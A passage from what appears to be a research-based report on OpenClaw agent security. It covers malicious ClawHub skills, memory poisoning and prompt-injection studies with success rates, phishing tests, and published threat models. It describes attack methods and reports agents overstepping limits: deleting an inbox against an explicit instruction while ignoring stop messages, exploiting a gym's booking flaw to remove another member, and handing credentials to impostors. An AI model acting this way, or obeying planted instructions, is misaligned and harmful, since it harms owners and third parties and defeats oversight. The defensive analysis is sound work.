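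Thirteen of the messaging advisories had the same cause. OpenClaw let owners list the people allowed to contact the agent, but on several services it identified them by display name or username, which other people can adopt. The developers had built this matching as a convenience, and an automated test checked that usernames worked on Telegram. The maintainers switched to the permanent account numbers that the services assign and changed the Telegram test to check that OpenClaw rejects usernames.

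Other fixes came closer to addressing the design problem. Until February, OpenClaw did not check the sandbox's settings before passing them to Docker, the software that runs its containers, so a bad setting could give the container access to the host. The maintainers also blocked one way for someone with a gateway token to rewrite the approval rules, and restricted which gateway addresses the agent's tools can use. According to GitLab, version 2026.2.14 fixed a flaw with a severity score of 7.6 involving connections to targets a user could specify.

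Suwansathit and colleagues argue that repairs of this kind will not be enough, because each part of OpenClaw applies its own trust rules. They describe three flaws, each rated moderate or high, that together let a model's tool call run commands on the host. No single check covered the whole sequence. They recommend one policy check across all the parts, and a separate, more trusted procedure for changing approval rules remotely.

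New disclosures slowed. The 470 advisories arrived at about 44 a week, while the project's own total had reached 647 by late August, which implies about nine a week after mid-April if both counts cover the same list. The kinds of problem people report may have changed less. In October, *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026) sorted reported OpenClaw weaknesses into standard categories. Failures of access control made up 35.3%, exposure of data or services 18.4%, and injection 16.7%. One user who had connected the agent to Discord and Telegram complained that it began sending messages on Discord and Instagram without permission. The percentages are shares of reported weaknesses and don't measure how often each kind causes harm.

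### What patching leaves in place

An owner who runs a current version and has replaced any leaked token no longer needs to worry about CVE-2026-25253. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes that kind of bug from a problem it considers built in. The IBM Research team reviewed OpenClaw's code as it stood in February 2026. They credit the maintainers with adding layers of defence, including lists of permitted senders and tools, sandboxes, and automated checks of skills. They also found that permissions could be set at several levels, with complicated rules about which takes precedence. An owner can easily write a policy that does something they didn't intend, and an audit may miss the mistake because the settings are technically valid.

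Eykholt and colleagues' more serious objection is that OpenClaw usually runs with the same rights as its owner, and that its main session runs outside the sandbox by default. The agent can therefore reach its own program files and settings. In theory, an instruction hidden in a web page could cause it to disable its own security features. If the owner has also allowed administrator commands without a password, an attacker who compromised the session could change the host's passwords and keep control of it. They call this "an intrinsic byproduct of the agent's power to act as the user" and do not report carrying it out.

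"Intrinsic" is a little too strong, because an owner can set up an agent to act for them in the calendar without being able to edit its own program. But a default installation still has a design flaw when fully patched, since whoever controls the agent can reach the settings that are supposed to restrict it.

Buying a commercial agent does not necessarily solve this. In 2025, before OpenClaw existed, the same team tested two proprietary agents and ran its own commands on the hosting systems of both. One was an assistant for fixing software bugs, whose developers regarded a user's request for help as consent to anything the agent then did. The testers hid instructions in a bug report so that human readers saw only blank space. Both products ran in containers that allowed outgoing connections and held sensitive material, such as copies of customers' code or details of internal services. The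 existing monitoring raised no alarm because the agents' actions came from a trusted internal service.

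## Malicious skills and altered memory: attacks that persist

Updating OpenClaw can close a flaw in its gateway but does little against a malicious skill, because the owner chose to install the skill. In the last week of January 2026, attackers began uploading such skills to ClawHub, OpenClaw's public registry. Secure Blink reports at least 14 between 27 and 29 January, and more than 230 across ClawHub and GitHub by 1 February.

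The security company Koi (2026) then checked all 2,857 skills on ClawHub and judged 341 (about 12%) malicious. It linked 335 of these to what appeared to be a single campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. An OpenClaw agent helped with the audit, and Koi researcher Oren Yomtov validated every finding.

### What the skills delivered

Koi counted 111 ClawHavoc skills posing as cryptocurrency tools, 57 as YouTube utilities and 17 as Google Workspace connectors. Their documentation looked professional, but the software it listed as a prerequisite was malware. On a Mac, this was Atomic Stealer, an infostealer that criminals can rent on Telegram for $500 to $1,000 a month. It collects saved passwords, browser data, Telegram sessions, login keys for other machines and the contents of more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet. Windows users got a trojan that could record their keystrokes.

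Refusing the extra download would not have protected a careful owner from three of the six skills outside the main campaign. Two hid a backdoor in working code, so ordinary use of the skill gave an outsider control of the machine. The third posed as a weather tool and sent a file of the agent's settings to an outside address.

### How many there were

Koi kept scanning and had found 824 malicious skills by 16 February. The registry had grown to more than 10,700 skills by then, so the malicious share had fallen to just under 8%. VPN Central's *ClawHavoc Poisons OpenClaw ClawHub with 1,184 Malicious Skills* gives a higher total for an earlier date. It says researchers had tied 1,184 packages to 12 accounts by 5 February, with 677 uploaded by one account. The two counts can't cover the same thing. The larger one may include packages that ClawHub had already removed, or count several versions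 of one skill separately.

In a third estimate, the security company Bitdefender found malicious code in about 17% of the skills it analysed in the first weeks. The estimates range from one skill in thirteen to one in six, depending on the date and the method. None of them measures the number of victims, and people don't choose skills at random.

MITRE records a case separate from ClawHavoc, dated 26 January, in which security researchers published a poisoned skill to show that the attack was possible. An instruction hidden in the skill could cause the agent to run code on the user's machine. The researchers also exploited weaknesses in the registry's programming interface to make the skill look trustworthy. MITRE reports more than 4,000 downloads within an hour, but this is a poor measure of how many people ran the skill, since creating false trust was part of the experiment.

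### How the registry responded

At the start of the campaign, anyone whose GitHub account was more than a week old could publish on ClawHub. OpenClaw first responded, on 2 or 3 February, by letting users report suspicious skills. ClawHub later added two automatic checks: VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus programs, and ClawScan, which analyses a skill's code. ClawHub blocks downloads of skills that these checks flag as malicious.

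Unit 42, the threat research team at Palo Alto Networks, examined the registry between February and May and found five malicious skills that nobody had blocked. Two delivered Mac infostealers through the same kind of fake prerequisite as ClawHavoc. The registry had passed one of them and given no verdict on the other, although more than 300 examples of this pattern were already known. The publisher of another of the five had padded it to a size that many scanners skip.

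The remaining two made money without conventional malware. One offered financial advice and sent users to products through the publisher's affiliate links. It fetched its list of products from the publisher's website each time, so the publisher could change the advice after users had installed the skill. The other pooled cryptocurrency from many owners' agents for a token launch. Its operator had arranged to buy the token first, at the lowest price. Antivirus programs are not built to recognise either scheme, and no check at upload can establish what a skill will fetch later.

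OpenClaw deleted all five skills and banned the accounts. In June it announced that NVIDIA would also help screen skills. Unit 42 reported only the five skills it found, so that count can't be used to estimate how many malicious skills remained.

In the early campaign, some of the skills that posed as automatic updaters also created scheduled jobs on the host. These jobs kept the attackers' connection alive after the owner had removed the skill.

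### Interrupting a poisoned skill

Microsoft's researchers describe how such an attack could develop in five stages. They present the sequence as plausible, not as a record of one incident. A defender can take different action at each stage.

In the first stage, distribution, an attacker publishes the skill and promotes it or waits for people to find it by searching. A company can limit which publishers and sources its staff may install from. In the second stage, installation, a person may install the skill, or an agent in a permissive setup may install it because it looks relevant to a task. Microsoft advises companies to require explicit approval, as they would before running any outside code, to pin the approved version and to review updates. Refusing the skill at this stage stops the attack with almost no inconvenience to the owner.

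Once the skill is running, it may read the agent's tokens and transcripts, and alter its task files, schedules or configuration. Separate credentials with few permissions reduce what the skill can steal, and files that the agent's account cannot edit reduce what it can change. In the fourth stage, the attacker uses the stolen tokens through the normal interfaces of the mail or code service. This is hard to detect, but short-lived tokens limit how long it can continue.

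The last stage is a persistent change to the configuration, such as a new scheduled run, an altered task, a permanently approved tool or a new OAuth consent for an outside program. The mail or cloud provider stores the consent, so it would remain even if the owner wiped the host and reinstalled everything. Microsoft advises owners to review the agent's saved instructions regularly for unexpected rules and newly trusted sources.

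Removing the skill fully fixes the problem only if the attack stopped before the third stage. An owner who discovers a bad skill a week after installing it usually can't know whether the attack got that far, so they also have to check the tokens, schedules and saved instructions.

Microsoft also describes a variant that doesn't use a skill. Some owners schedule their agents to read a shared feed such as Moltbook, where agents post and read one another's messages. One malicious post there could reach many agents at once, and any of them might save part of it.

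### A live test of altered state

*Your Agent, Their Asset* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, April 2026) measures what an agent does after someone has altered its saved files. It divides persistent state into capability, identity and knowledge. Capability consists of the agent's skills, including any scripts. Identity covers the files that describe the agent's character, its rules and its owner. Knowledge is its long-term memory of facts, preferences and habits. The model reads identity and knowledge as text, but a skill's script can run on the host without the model reading the code.

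The team ran OpenClaw on a Mac mini with working access to Gmail, the payment service Stripe and the machine's files. Stripe was in test mode, and the researchers controlled every email address involved. They chose 12 harmful outcomes. Six were leaks of data such as a passport scan or customer records, and six were actions that are hard to reverse, such as refunding every recent charge or permanently deleting email.

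The researchers tested each model five times on 88 cases, 12 with clean state and 76 with one kind of state altered. In most of the altered cases, false material was planted in one session and an ordinary-looking request in a later session set off the harm. An attack counted as successful only if the agent acted without asking for confirmation. The researchers checked this against outside evidence, such as the arrival of an email or Stripe's records.

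| Model | Clean state | Capability altered | Identity altered | Knowledge altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10.0% | 55.4% | 33.1% | 44.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 25.0% | 57.7% | 63.1% | 80.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.7% | 88.5% | 85.4% | 89.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.7% | 71.5% | 75.4% | 83.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 68.3% | 64.3% | 74.4% |

Even before their state was altered, the agents took the harmful action without asking in about a quarter of cases. Altering one kind of state roughly tripled that rate. Opus 4.6 was by far the most resistant model, but its rate also more than tripled whichever kind the researchers altered.

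In one case, an agent with a clean memory treated a batch of refunds as a serious financial step and asked before processing them. After researchers planted a false record that the owner made such refunds routinely, the agent processed them without asking. The false record made the refunds seem normal, so the model's caution about unusual requests no longer applied.

On average, the agents took the harmful action in 90.8% of cases when the false facts were in the memory file, compared with about 70% when similar material appeared earlier in the same conversation. For Opus 4.6, the rates were 80% and 40%.

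The capability column combines results for malicious written instructions and malicious scripts, which are very different. Opus 4.6 followed malicious text in a skill's written instructions only 3.3% of the time but ran malicious scripts every time. GPT-5.4 sometimes read a script first and refused to run it, but still ran 77.1% of the malicious scripts.

### The defences and what they cost

The team tried three defences on Sonnet 4.5, the model with the highest rates after poisoning. The first added safety facts to the memory file, such as that refunds are irreversible. The second added rules to the behaviour instructions, such as to confirm before acting on outside systems. The third was GuardianClaw, a security skill with a checklist for the agent to complete before any consequential action.

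| Defence on Sonnet 4.5 | Clean state | Capability altered | Identity altered | Knowledge altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 88.5% | 85.4% | 89.2% |
| Safety facts in memory | 8.3% | 76.9% | 36.2% | 35.8% |
| Rules in behaviour instructions | 13.3% | 75.4% | 49.2% | 55.0% |
| Checklist installed but not loaded | 16.7% | 83.1% | 76.2% | 71.7% |
| Checklist loaded every session | 1.7% | 63.8% | 9.2% | 17.5% |

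The checklist worked best, but only when the researchers loaded it at the start of each session. When they just installed it, the agent did not load it on its own, even before sensitive operations. None of the defences did much against altered skills, because a script can do damage without the model considering the checklist. Wang and colleagues conclude that this kind of attack needs controls outside the model, such as signed code, sandboxes and monitoring of running programs.

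These scores may overstate how well the checklist works. A request for confirmation counted as a successful defence, so an agent that asked for confirmation of every action would have had a perfect score despite being useless in practice. The study does not measure how often the checklist interrupts legitimate work.

It does measure the effect on legitimate updates for a fourth defence, an instruction to propose any lasting change to the memory and identity files and wait for the owner's approval. On average, the instruction cut the share of malicious changes that the agents wrote from 87.0% to 5.0%. But it also cut the share of legitimate updates they wrote, such as recording a contact's details, from 100% to about 6%, and no model wrote more than 13.2% of them.

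Wang and colleagues describe this as a basic conflict between safety and an agent's ability to learn, which is a little too pessimistic. The agents were instructed to wait for approval, so many of the missing updates were presumably proposals that an owner could have accepted in a few seconds. But an owner who gets thirty proposals a day may well start accepting them unread. The agents also had little basis for telling good changes from bad, because the researchers had deliberately written both sets of requests in the same form.

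A larger limit for ordinary owners is that the test system sent its prompts over Telegram, the channel an owner would use, and many of them told the agent directly to change its files. The rates therefore show what can happen once an attacker can send the agent instructions through that channel, not how often a stranger's email would succeed. The study also covers only one agent program, four models and 12 scenarios that experienced attackers designed by hand. It did not combine two kinds of altered state, which might have raised the rates.

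### Why a restart does not help

When an always-on agent restarts, the old conversation ends but the agent loads the same saved files, including any false fact or planted rule in them. A restart therefore doesn't fix the problem, though it often fixes other misbehaving programs by returning them to a known condition. Deleting the email that introduced the false fact or rule still leaves the note that the agent made from it.

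OWASP (2026), which publishes security guidance, makes the same contrast in a conference presentation. An ordinary prompt injection stops working when the session ends, whereas corrupted memory persists across sessions, users and restarts. The injected text also appears in the log of the conversation where it arrived, but once the agent has saved it, it looks as if it had always been in the agent's memory.

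Persistence also makes a single successful attack more harmful. Suppose an agent receives 200 malicious messages in a year, and each has an independent 0.5% chance of succeeding. The probability that at least one succeeds is about 63%. That success would spoil only one session if the agent starts afresh each time, but if the agent saves what it was told, it can affect every later session until someone finds it.

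These attacks persist partly because an agent's saved notes don't keep a record of where their contents came from. In February, MITRE found that OpenClaw stored web page text, the owner's commands and output from skills in the same way, with no trust levels or expiry dates. HiddenLayer, a company that tests AI security, showed that a malicious web page could lead the agent to add lasting instructions to itself that let an outsider keep sending it commands. In August, Walsh's report for the company IronCore Labs, *Pwning OpenClaw and Other Agents with Prompt Laundering*, reported that GPT-5.4 recognised most direct injections. However, its warnings disappeared when the agent summarised the messages into memory, and the content remained there after Walsh deleted the emails. OpenClaw's rule of keeping untrusted items out of long-term memory can work only if the first summary still marks those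 items as untrusted.

*MemHarmBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) follows planted rules from one session to the next. In its opening example, an imported note names the wrong company as the recipient of travel reimbursements. The agent saves this as a standing rule, and someone then removes the note. When the owner later asks for a routine expense summary, the agent produces a complete and tidy one that names the wrong company.

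Researchers tested OpenClaw and the coding agent Claude Code, each with two models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 288 invented cases. When an agent had saved a rule from outside content, it followed that rule in a later session 59% to 76% of the time, depending on the agent and model. In 56% of these sessions on average, the agent followed the rule, completed the requested task and showed no sign of malfunction. An owner who watches for failed tasks or erratic behaviour would have missed the attack in those sessions.

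The planted rules lost influence slowly. In a separate test with Claude Code, the researchers inserted four unrelated work sessions between planting a rule and the later task. In cases where the agent had saved the rule, it obeyed 60% of the time with GPT-5, down from 70% without the extra sessions, and 50% with Gemini, down from 62.5%.

*MemHarmBench* made it easy to get a rule saved, though. The opening task asked the agent to adopt a working convention, and the researchers prompted it again if the first attempt failed. The percentages also exclude every case where the agent saved nothing, so they are good evidence of what a saved rule can do but not of how often a stranger can get one saved.

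People have tried to alter the memory of both agents and chat assistants outside the laboratory, but there is not yet a good public account of how much harm this has caused. The security company Snyk documented malicious ClawHub skills that altered agents' behaviour instructions and memory files. Automation Switch cites a Microsoft finding from February 2026 of 50 attempts by 31 companies to influence what AI assistants remember. Those attempts concerned chat assistants such as Copilot and ChatGPT, and Microsoft said that in several cases it could no longer reproduce the behaviour.

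An owner can reduce the risk without giving up memory. Behaviour instructions rarely need to change, so the owner can use the operating system to make them read-only to the agent's account. Memory has to stay writable, but the owner can keep dated copies and check what has changed since the last review. The owner also needs these copies to restore a clean state after a compromise.

### Deception that leaves no trace in the agent

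An attacker does not always need to make a lasting change to the agent. In *Phishing for Lobsters* (2026), the security company Varonis describes sending fraudulent emails to an OpenClaw agent it had built, which managed a Gmail inbox full of realistic but invented business material. Varonis tested two models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, and two sets of instructions. One set covered only productivity, and the other also told the agent to watch for phishing and verify who was asking.

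In the first test, someone posing as a team leader wrote from an outside Gmail address during a supposed emergency and asked for access to a test system. Pinchy searched the mailbox and sent back cloud keys, database passwords and server logins. In the second, a casual request for the week's customer list produced the records of 247 customers. Pinchy failed both tests under both sets of instructions.

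Pinchy did better against technical traps. When Varonis registered a fake timesheet application and tried to get permission to use the Google account, Pinchy checked where the login would lead and stopped. When an email offered a $100 gift card, Pinchy refused at once under the stricter instructions, but under the others it opened the fraudulent site and entered made-up details before concluding that the offer was phishing.

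Varonis did not alter Pinchy's memory or settings in these tests. An owner who inspected the agent's files for planted rules would find nothing wrong, even though an outsider now had working passwords. Owners therefore have to review what the agent has sent as well as its saved state. Varonis recommends human approval before the agent forwards credentials or writes to an address for the first time, which would have interrupted both failures.

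Varonis ran a small test with four scenarios. It does not say how many times it ran each one, and it gives no rates to support its claim that the stricter instructions "measurably reduced compromise rates". The two failures still matter because the emails contained nothing for an injection filter to detect. They were plausible requests of a kind that colleagues send every week, and the agent did not check who had sent them.

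### What better resistance to injection changes

Newer models are harder to fool with crude injections, which makes the first step of many attacks more difficult. In early experiments for *Bad Memory*, Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026) tried to use outside text to get coding agents to rewrite their own memory. This did not easily succeed, though they did not measure a success rate. Their result is compatible with the high acceptance rates in *Your Agent, Their Asset*, where the requests came through a channel the agent had reason to trust.

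They then planted the instructions in the files themselves and gave Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex ordinary work to do. In ten attempts each, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 never obeyed a planted rule to expose a private key. But Opus 4.7 installed an outdated software package with known flaws nine times out of ten, and GPT-5.5 did so eight times. GPT-5.5 also recommended a planted credit card every time, while Opus 4.7 never did. Both models were much less reliable at rejecting instructions that could have been a project's normal requirements or an owner's preferences than at rejecting the plainly harmful one, and a competent attacker would choose the kind that looks normal.

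Altered memory can also affect the code an agent writes. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, followed the private-key rule in six of ten first sessions and in all ten later ones. Gadgil and colleagues attribute the rise to the code it had written in the first session, which made the rule look like established practice. That code would have remained even if someone had deleted the rule.

In these tests, a model could refuse to follow a malicious rule without removing it. When the researchers repeated the private-key test over several sessions, Opus 4.7 refused every time but never removed the rule from the file. In the credit card test, it typically warned the user, offered to delete the rule and waited for an answer, so the rule was still there at the end of nine sequences out of ten. That caution is defensible, because an agent that deletes its owner's instructions on suspicion could itself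 do considerable damage. But an owner may switch to a cheaper model for routine jobs, and in single sessions Haiku 4.5 followed the private-key rule eight times out of ten. A warning from a strong model is therefore a reason to open the file and remove the rule before any other model reads it.

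## Damage without an attacker: a deleted inbox and a gym's booking system

An always-on agent can also do damage when nobody has attacked it. In February 2026 an OpenClaw agent deleted its owner's email, and in April another removed a stranger from a gym's waiting list. There is no sign in either case that anyone stole a token, planted a skill or altered the agent's memory.

### The deleted inbox

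Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, works on getting AI systems to do what people intend. On 23 February she posted that her agent had deleted her email against her wishes. The post had close to 10 million views by early March, according to *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* (Ahmed, 2026).

Yue ran OpenClaw on a Mac mini. After trying it for weeks on a small test inbox, she asked it to check her real one and suggest what to archive or delete. Her message, which Willison (2026) reproduces, ended "don't action until I tell you to". The agent trashed and archived hundreds of emails without showing her a plan, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*.

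Yue blames compaction. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a conversation grows too long, OpenClaw replaces the older part with a short summary. The emails the agent reads count towards the limit, and Yue's real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction. She says the agent lost her instruction as a result. As Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* explains, she had given the instruction only in the chat, whereas an instruction in the agent's memory file would have survived.

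Her explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. TechCrunch's *A Meta AI security researcher said an OpenClaw agent ran amok* suggests that the agent may have gone back to its instructions for the test inbox, but says TechCrunch could not verify what happened. When Yue later asked the agent whether it remembered her rule, it replied, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." This reply does not rule out the compaction theory, because her question had just restated the rule and the model could have given the same answer without the original in its context. A record of the text that the model received before each deletion would be much better evidence.

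It is also unclear how much mail was lost. According to some reports, the agent wiped the whole inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* describes an attempt to delete emails. Archived mail stays in the account, and most mail services keep deleted messages for a while, so Yue may have been able to recover much of the mail.

Afterwards, the agent saved Yue's rule to its memory, which protects the rule from the next compaction but does not enforce it. A read-only mail token would have been safer. Yue had asked only for suggestions, which require only read access, and the mail service would have refused every deletion even after the agent lost her instruction.

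### Why she could not stop it from her phone

Yue's screenshots show that at 6:00 pm she asked the agent what it was doing. She then wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and, at 6:03, "STOP OPENCLAW". The deletions continued until she ran to the Mac mini and killed the agent's processes.

OpenClaw already had a stop command. A message containing only the word "stop" would have aborted the task, according to a reply to Yue that PC Gamer reproduces, but she never sent one. The gateway checked for certain complete messages and treated anything else as conversation.

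The maintainers soon extended the list. According to the release notes (OpenClaw, 2026), a test version numbered 24 February added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that", and allowed for exclamation marks. OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* now also lists "stop don't do anything". The release notes do not mention Yue, but all three of her orders would now work.

A message that is not on the list takes longer to have any effect. According to OpenClaw's *Command queue*, by default OpenClaw passes it to the model only after the current tool calls have finished. A comment in one of the commands on Yue's screen described a loop that would continue until all the old mail had gone, so her messages may have been waiting behind it. This documentation is newer than the incident, so the default in February may have been different. Owners can now choose a setting that makes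 any new message abort the active run.

### The gym's waiting list

The second incident happened in April but became widely known on 10 August, when Australia's ABC reported it. The ABC named the owner only as Andrew. He sent requests to OpenClaw through WhatsApp and had already used it for his email, calendar and restaurant bookings, according to SigmaLive's *AI agent hacks gym to secure pilates class spot*, a republished BBC report. OpenClaw was running on Claude Opus 4.6.

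Andrew asked the agent to book him into a popular class. It found a flaw in the gym's booking software and reserved classes further ahead than the gym allowed, by weeks in some accounts and months in others. Later, when he was fourth on a waiting list, he asked whether it could move him to the top. The agent removed the person in first place and told Andrew this was a test. Fox News reports that he moved up only to third and still had no place in the class.

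Andrew told the agent to undo the change, but it could not. The person it had removed would have had to rejoin at the back of the queue, according to Men's Fitness. Andrew's request was not entirely harmless, since moving up a waiting list puts someone else further down, but he had asked whether a move was possible and had not asked the agent to remove anyone.

Andrew then had the agent draft a report of the flaw for the software provider, and approved it before it was sent. The provider told the ABC that it did not discuss specific security matters, and Anthropic did not respond. Peter Steinberger, OpenClaw's creator, told Information Age that the case was "pretty fun", that any agent program could do the same, and that the latest models from leading labs would usually refuse. That last point is only partly reassuring, because Opus 4.6 had been by far the most resistant of the four models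 that Wang, Tu and colleagues tested with altered state, although they were testing for a different problem.

The story depends heavily on Andrew's own account and his chat with the agent. He works for a company that sells AI products, and he later deleted his blog post about the incident and declined a BBC interview. Information Age quotes a reader who distrusted the story because of Andrew's job, and Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* says some stories of this kind have "the feeling of a marketing stunt". The ABC did not name the gym or the software, so the story is hard for outsiders to check. The Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber security agency, published advice the next day, but ASD (2026) responds to the ABC's report and does not independently confirm it.

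### Harm to other people

Yue chose to connect her own mailbox, but the person on the waiting list had not agreed to any risk from Andrew's agent. Other OpenClaw incidents have affected outsiders too. Bloomberg's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026) reports that the software engineer Chris Boyd gave his agent access to iMessage, and that the agent sent him and his wife more than 500 messages and wrote to random contacts. Willison describes an agent that published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain a Python charting library, after he rejected its code. Some readers doubted that the agent had acted on its own.

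Hayden Delaney, a technology lawyer, told the ABC that only a legal person can be liable. The Next Web's *Told to book a gym class, an AI agent hacked the website* lists the user, OpenClaw's developers, the model's maker and the gym as candidates, and finds little settled law for choosing among them. An owner therefore can't safely assume that someone else will be liable.

Clearer instructions would help only a little. Yue stated a limit in advance, and the agent did not keep to it. Fox News suggests telling the agent to use only the options normally available to its owner and not to exploit security weaknesses. But Engadget reasonably asks whether anyone booking a gym class should have to tell the agent not to hack anything.

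### Why the same permissions matter in both kinds of failure

A compromised agent acts for someone other than its owner, such as a thief with its gateway token or the writer of an injected instruction, while a malfunctioning agent does something its owner did not want without any outsider directing it. The blast radius is the same in both cases because a valid token gives the same access regardless of who uses it or why. An intruder could have used the permission that let Yue's agent trash her mail, so removing it would have protected her from both intruders and malfunctions.

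The gym case shows that a list of permissions can understate the blast radius. If Andrew had counted his connections as the office manager's firm did, he would have listed only his own gym account. The agent reached another member's place because it could send its own requests to a service that did not properly check what it was allowed to change. An owner cannot inspect every outside service for such flaws, but can give the agent a booking tool that makes only ordinary reservations and require approval for anything else. Running the agent on its host without a sandbox also widens the damage from any mistake the model makes, according to Ying, Yang and colleagues (2026) in *Uncovering Security Threats and Architecting Defenses in Autonomous Agents*.

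Compromises and malfunctions need different repairs. After a compromise, the owner has to assume that someone has copied the credentials and may have planted a way back in. Changing every password does very little to fix a malfunction, which calls for narrower permissions or a better-designed task. But Yue could not have known at 6:00 pm which she was dealing with, since any stranger's email in that inbox could have contained an instruction to delete the rest. It is safer to begin containment as if the agent were compromised, then work out the cause from the logs.

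### Are these security problems?

Many engineers would call both incidents reliability failures rather than security failures, because neither involved an adversary. They have a point. A software patch or a malware scan would not have helped Yue, who called the episode a "rookie mistake" and said she had become overconfident after the test inbox. Niusha Shafiabady, a professor of IT, told Information Age that the gym case was a "textbook alignment failure". A security team that investigated every request an agent misread would have little time to deal with intruders.

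The objection is weaker for the gym. To the booking company, someone without permission used a flaw to change a customer's record, and the company has to fix the flaw whatever the motive. Schneier (2026), in *AI Genie in the Wild*, expects AI systems to find and exploit any vulnerability, and concludes that defences must improve very fast. ASD calls the agent's behaviour specification gaming, meaning it met a goal through a shortcut that conflicted with the user's intention. But much of ASD's advice is ordinary security practice, such as restricting the agent's access, having a person approve its actions, and checking who is using an online service.

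A threat model that lists only intruders would miss both the inbox deletion and the gym booking incident. Employers already have to guard against trusted staff who do damage with legitimate access, sometimes by accident. Krebs on Security (2026) describes AI assistants as blurring the line between "trusted co-worker and insider threat". Distinguishing reliability problems from security problems helps an owner find the cause of a failure, but it is a poor guide to what access to grant.

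### What a stop control needs

A stop control would not have helped the person on the waiting list, because the agent had finished before Andrew knew. Irreversible actions need approval beforehand, enforced in code. Yue's case was different because the damage continued while she watched. At two emails a second, an agent would trash 360 in the three minutes between her first and last messages.

The control has to work without the model reading a message or agreeing to it. OpenClaw's stop phrases do, but the owner has to type one of them exactly while panicking, and both the messaging service and the gateway have to be working. An owner therefore needs a second control that does not depend on the agent, such as a way to shut down the host from a phone or the mail provider's page for withdrawing an app's access.

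Stopping the conversation may not stop everything the agent has started. OpenClaw can cancel queued messages before it aborts the active run, so that they do not start new work. But this covers only one session, and a scheduled job may be running in another. OpenClaw's instructions for ending some background processes are to ask the agent, which is little help when the agent is ignoring its owner. If the owner kills the gateway instead, the operating system may restart it automatically. Shutting down the host avoids all of these problems, provided that the agent does not start again with the machine. The owner should also revoke the agent's tokens in case someone has copied them.

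People are slow to notice trouble, especially at night, so some limits should be automatic. Ying and colleagues propose operating-system monitoring that ends a process or isolates a container when its activity looks abnormal. Their design is theoretical, and an owner could start with something simpler, such as a cap of 20 deletions an hour. The cap has to run in a separate program that holds the real mail credential, because an agent with its own copy could bypass the cap.

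Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports that AI agents have used hacking, deception and other unauthorised tactics in controlled tests. This is a good reason to keep stop controls and logs beyond the agent's reach. At home, the owner could send the logs to a second machine where the agent's account can add entries but cannot edit or delete them.

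## What published threat models cover and what they omit

By May 2026, an owner who wanted a threat model for an always-on agent could start from four public documents on OpenClaw or agents like it: the project's own draft, an investigation by MITRE, an analysis published by the Cloud Security Alliance (an industry body), and guidance from the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes (an intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US). Only the Five Eyes guidance properly covers an agent that deletes its owner's mail by mistake, as Summer Yue's did.

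### Methods and intended readers

OpenClaw's *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)* is a community draft, most useful to people who develop the program or report flaws in it. It maps how data moves through OpenClaw and marks five trust boundaries: the message channels, the separation between sessions, the tools, outside content such as emails and web pages, and the supply of skills from ClawHub. It then uses ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems, to describe 22 threats, and rates 13 of them for likelihood and impact. It gives top priority to direct prompt injection, malicious skills and the theft of credentials by skills.

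MITRE looked for recurring steps in four incidents from 25 January to 3 February (the open control interfaces, the poisoned skill, the one-click takeover and HiddenLayer's malicious web page). These steps included prompt injection, misuse of the agent's tools and changes to its configuration. Sundar (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, calls the most important ones "chokepoint techniques that adversaries rely on".

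MITRE's table of techniques covers nine stages of an attack, from initial access to impact. For each technique, it gives the weakness in OpenClaw, possible mitigations and a maturity level, which MITRE uses as a stand-in for likelihood. "Realized" means someone has used the technique in the wild, and "demonstrated" means someone has shown it to work. Seven of the techniques were new. A security team could use the table to decide what to test, but researchers found or staged all four cases, so it is better evidence of what is feasible than of what criminals rely on. In February, the mitigation column contained only "still under investigation" for three techniques, including changes to the agent's configuration, which MITRE considers a chokepoint.

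*OpenClaw Threat Model* (Huang, 2026) analyses OpenClaw's source code using MAESTRO, a framework that divides an agent into seven layers, from the language model to the surrounding ecosystem of add-ons. It lists 39 threats and ties most of them to particular files, so a maintainer can find the relevant code. It also reports that OpenClaw did not detect unusual behaviour and lacked regular safety testing. Owners will find the analysis harder to use, because its mitigations mix existing protections with recommended ones.

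One of those mitigations is compaction, which Huang lists as a defence against someone who manipulates an agent gradually over many messages. Three days after the Alliance published his analysis, Yue blamed compaction for losing her instruction not to delete anything. Both may be right, since compaction can discard an owner's instructions as easily as an attacker's. A threat model that covers only attackers includes the benefit of compaction but omits the risk to the owner's instructions.

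Six agencies co-wrote the Five Eyes guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which CISA (2026) announced on 1 May. It is for governments, critical infrastructure operators and companies, and it covers agents in general. The agencies sort the risks into five categories and illustrate them with invented examples.

| Category | What can go wrong | One of the agencies' examples |
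|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access than it needs | An intruder uses a purchasing agent's broad access to approve payments |
| Design and configuration | Settings or components are unsafe from the start | A support agent keeps relying on a permission check from when it started up |
| Behaviour | An agent does something nobody intended | An agent told to keep a system running turns off security updates to avoid restarts |
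| Structural | A failure spreads between connected agents and tools | One agent invents a result and the next accepts it as true |
| Accountability | Nobody can establish what caused an outcome | Several agents share a payment decision and leave fragmented logs |

The guidance contains more than 100 recommended practices and does not rank them. Its most useful advice for a small firm is to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never give them broad access. By that standard, Yue's main inbox and the office manager's customer database were unsuitable for an agent.

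### Where the coverage runs out

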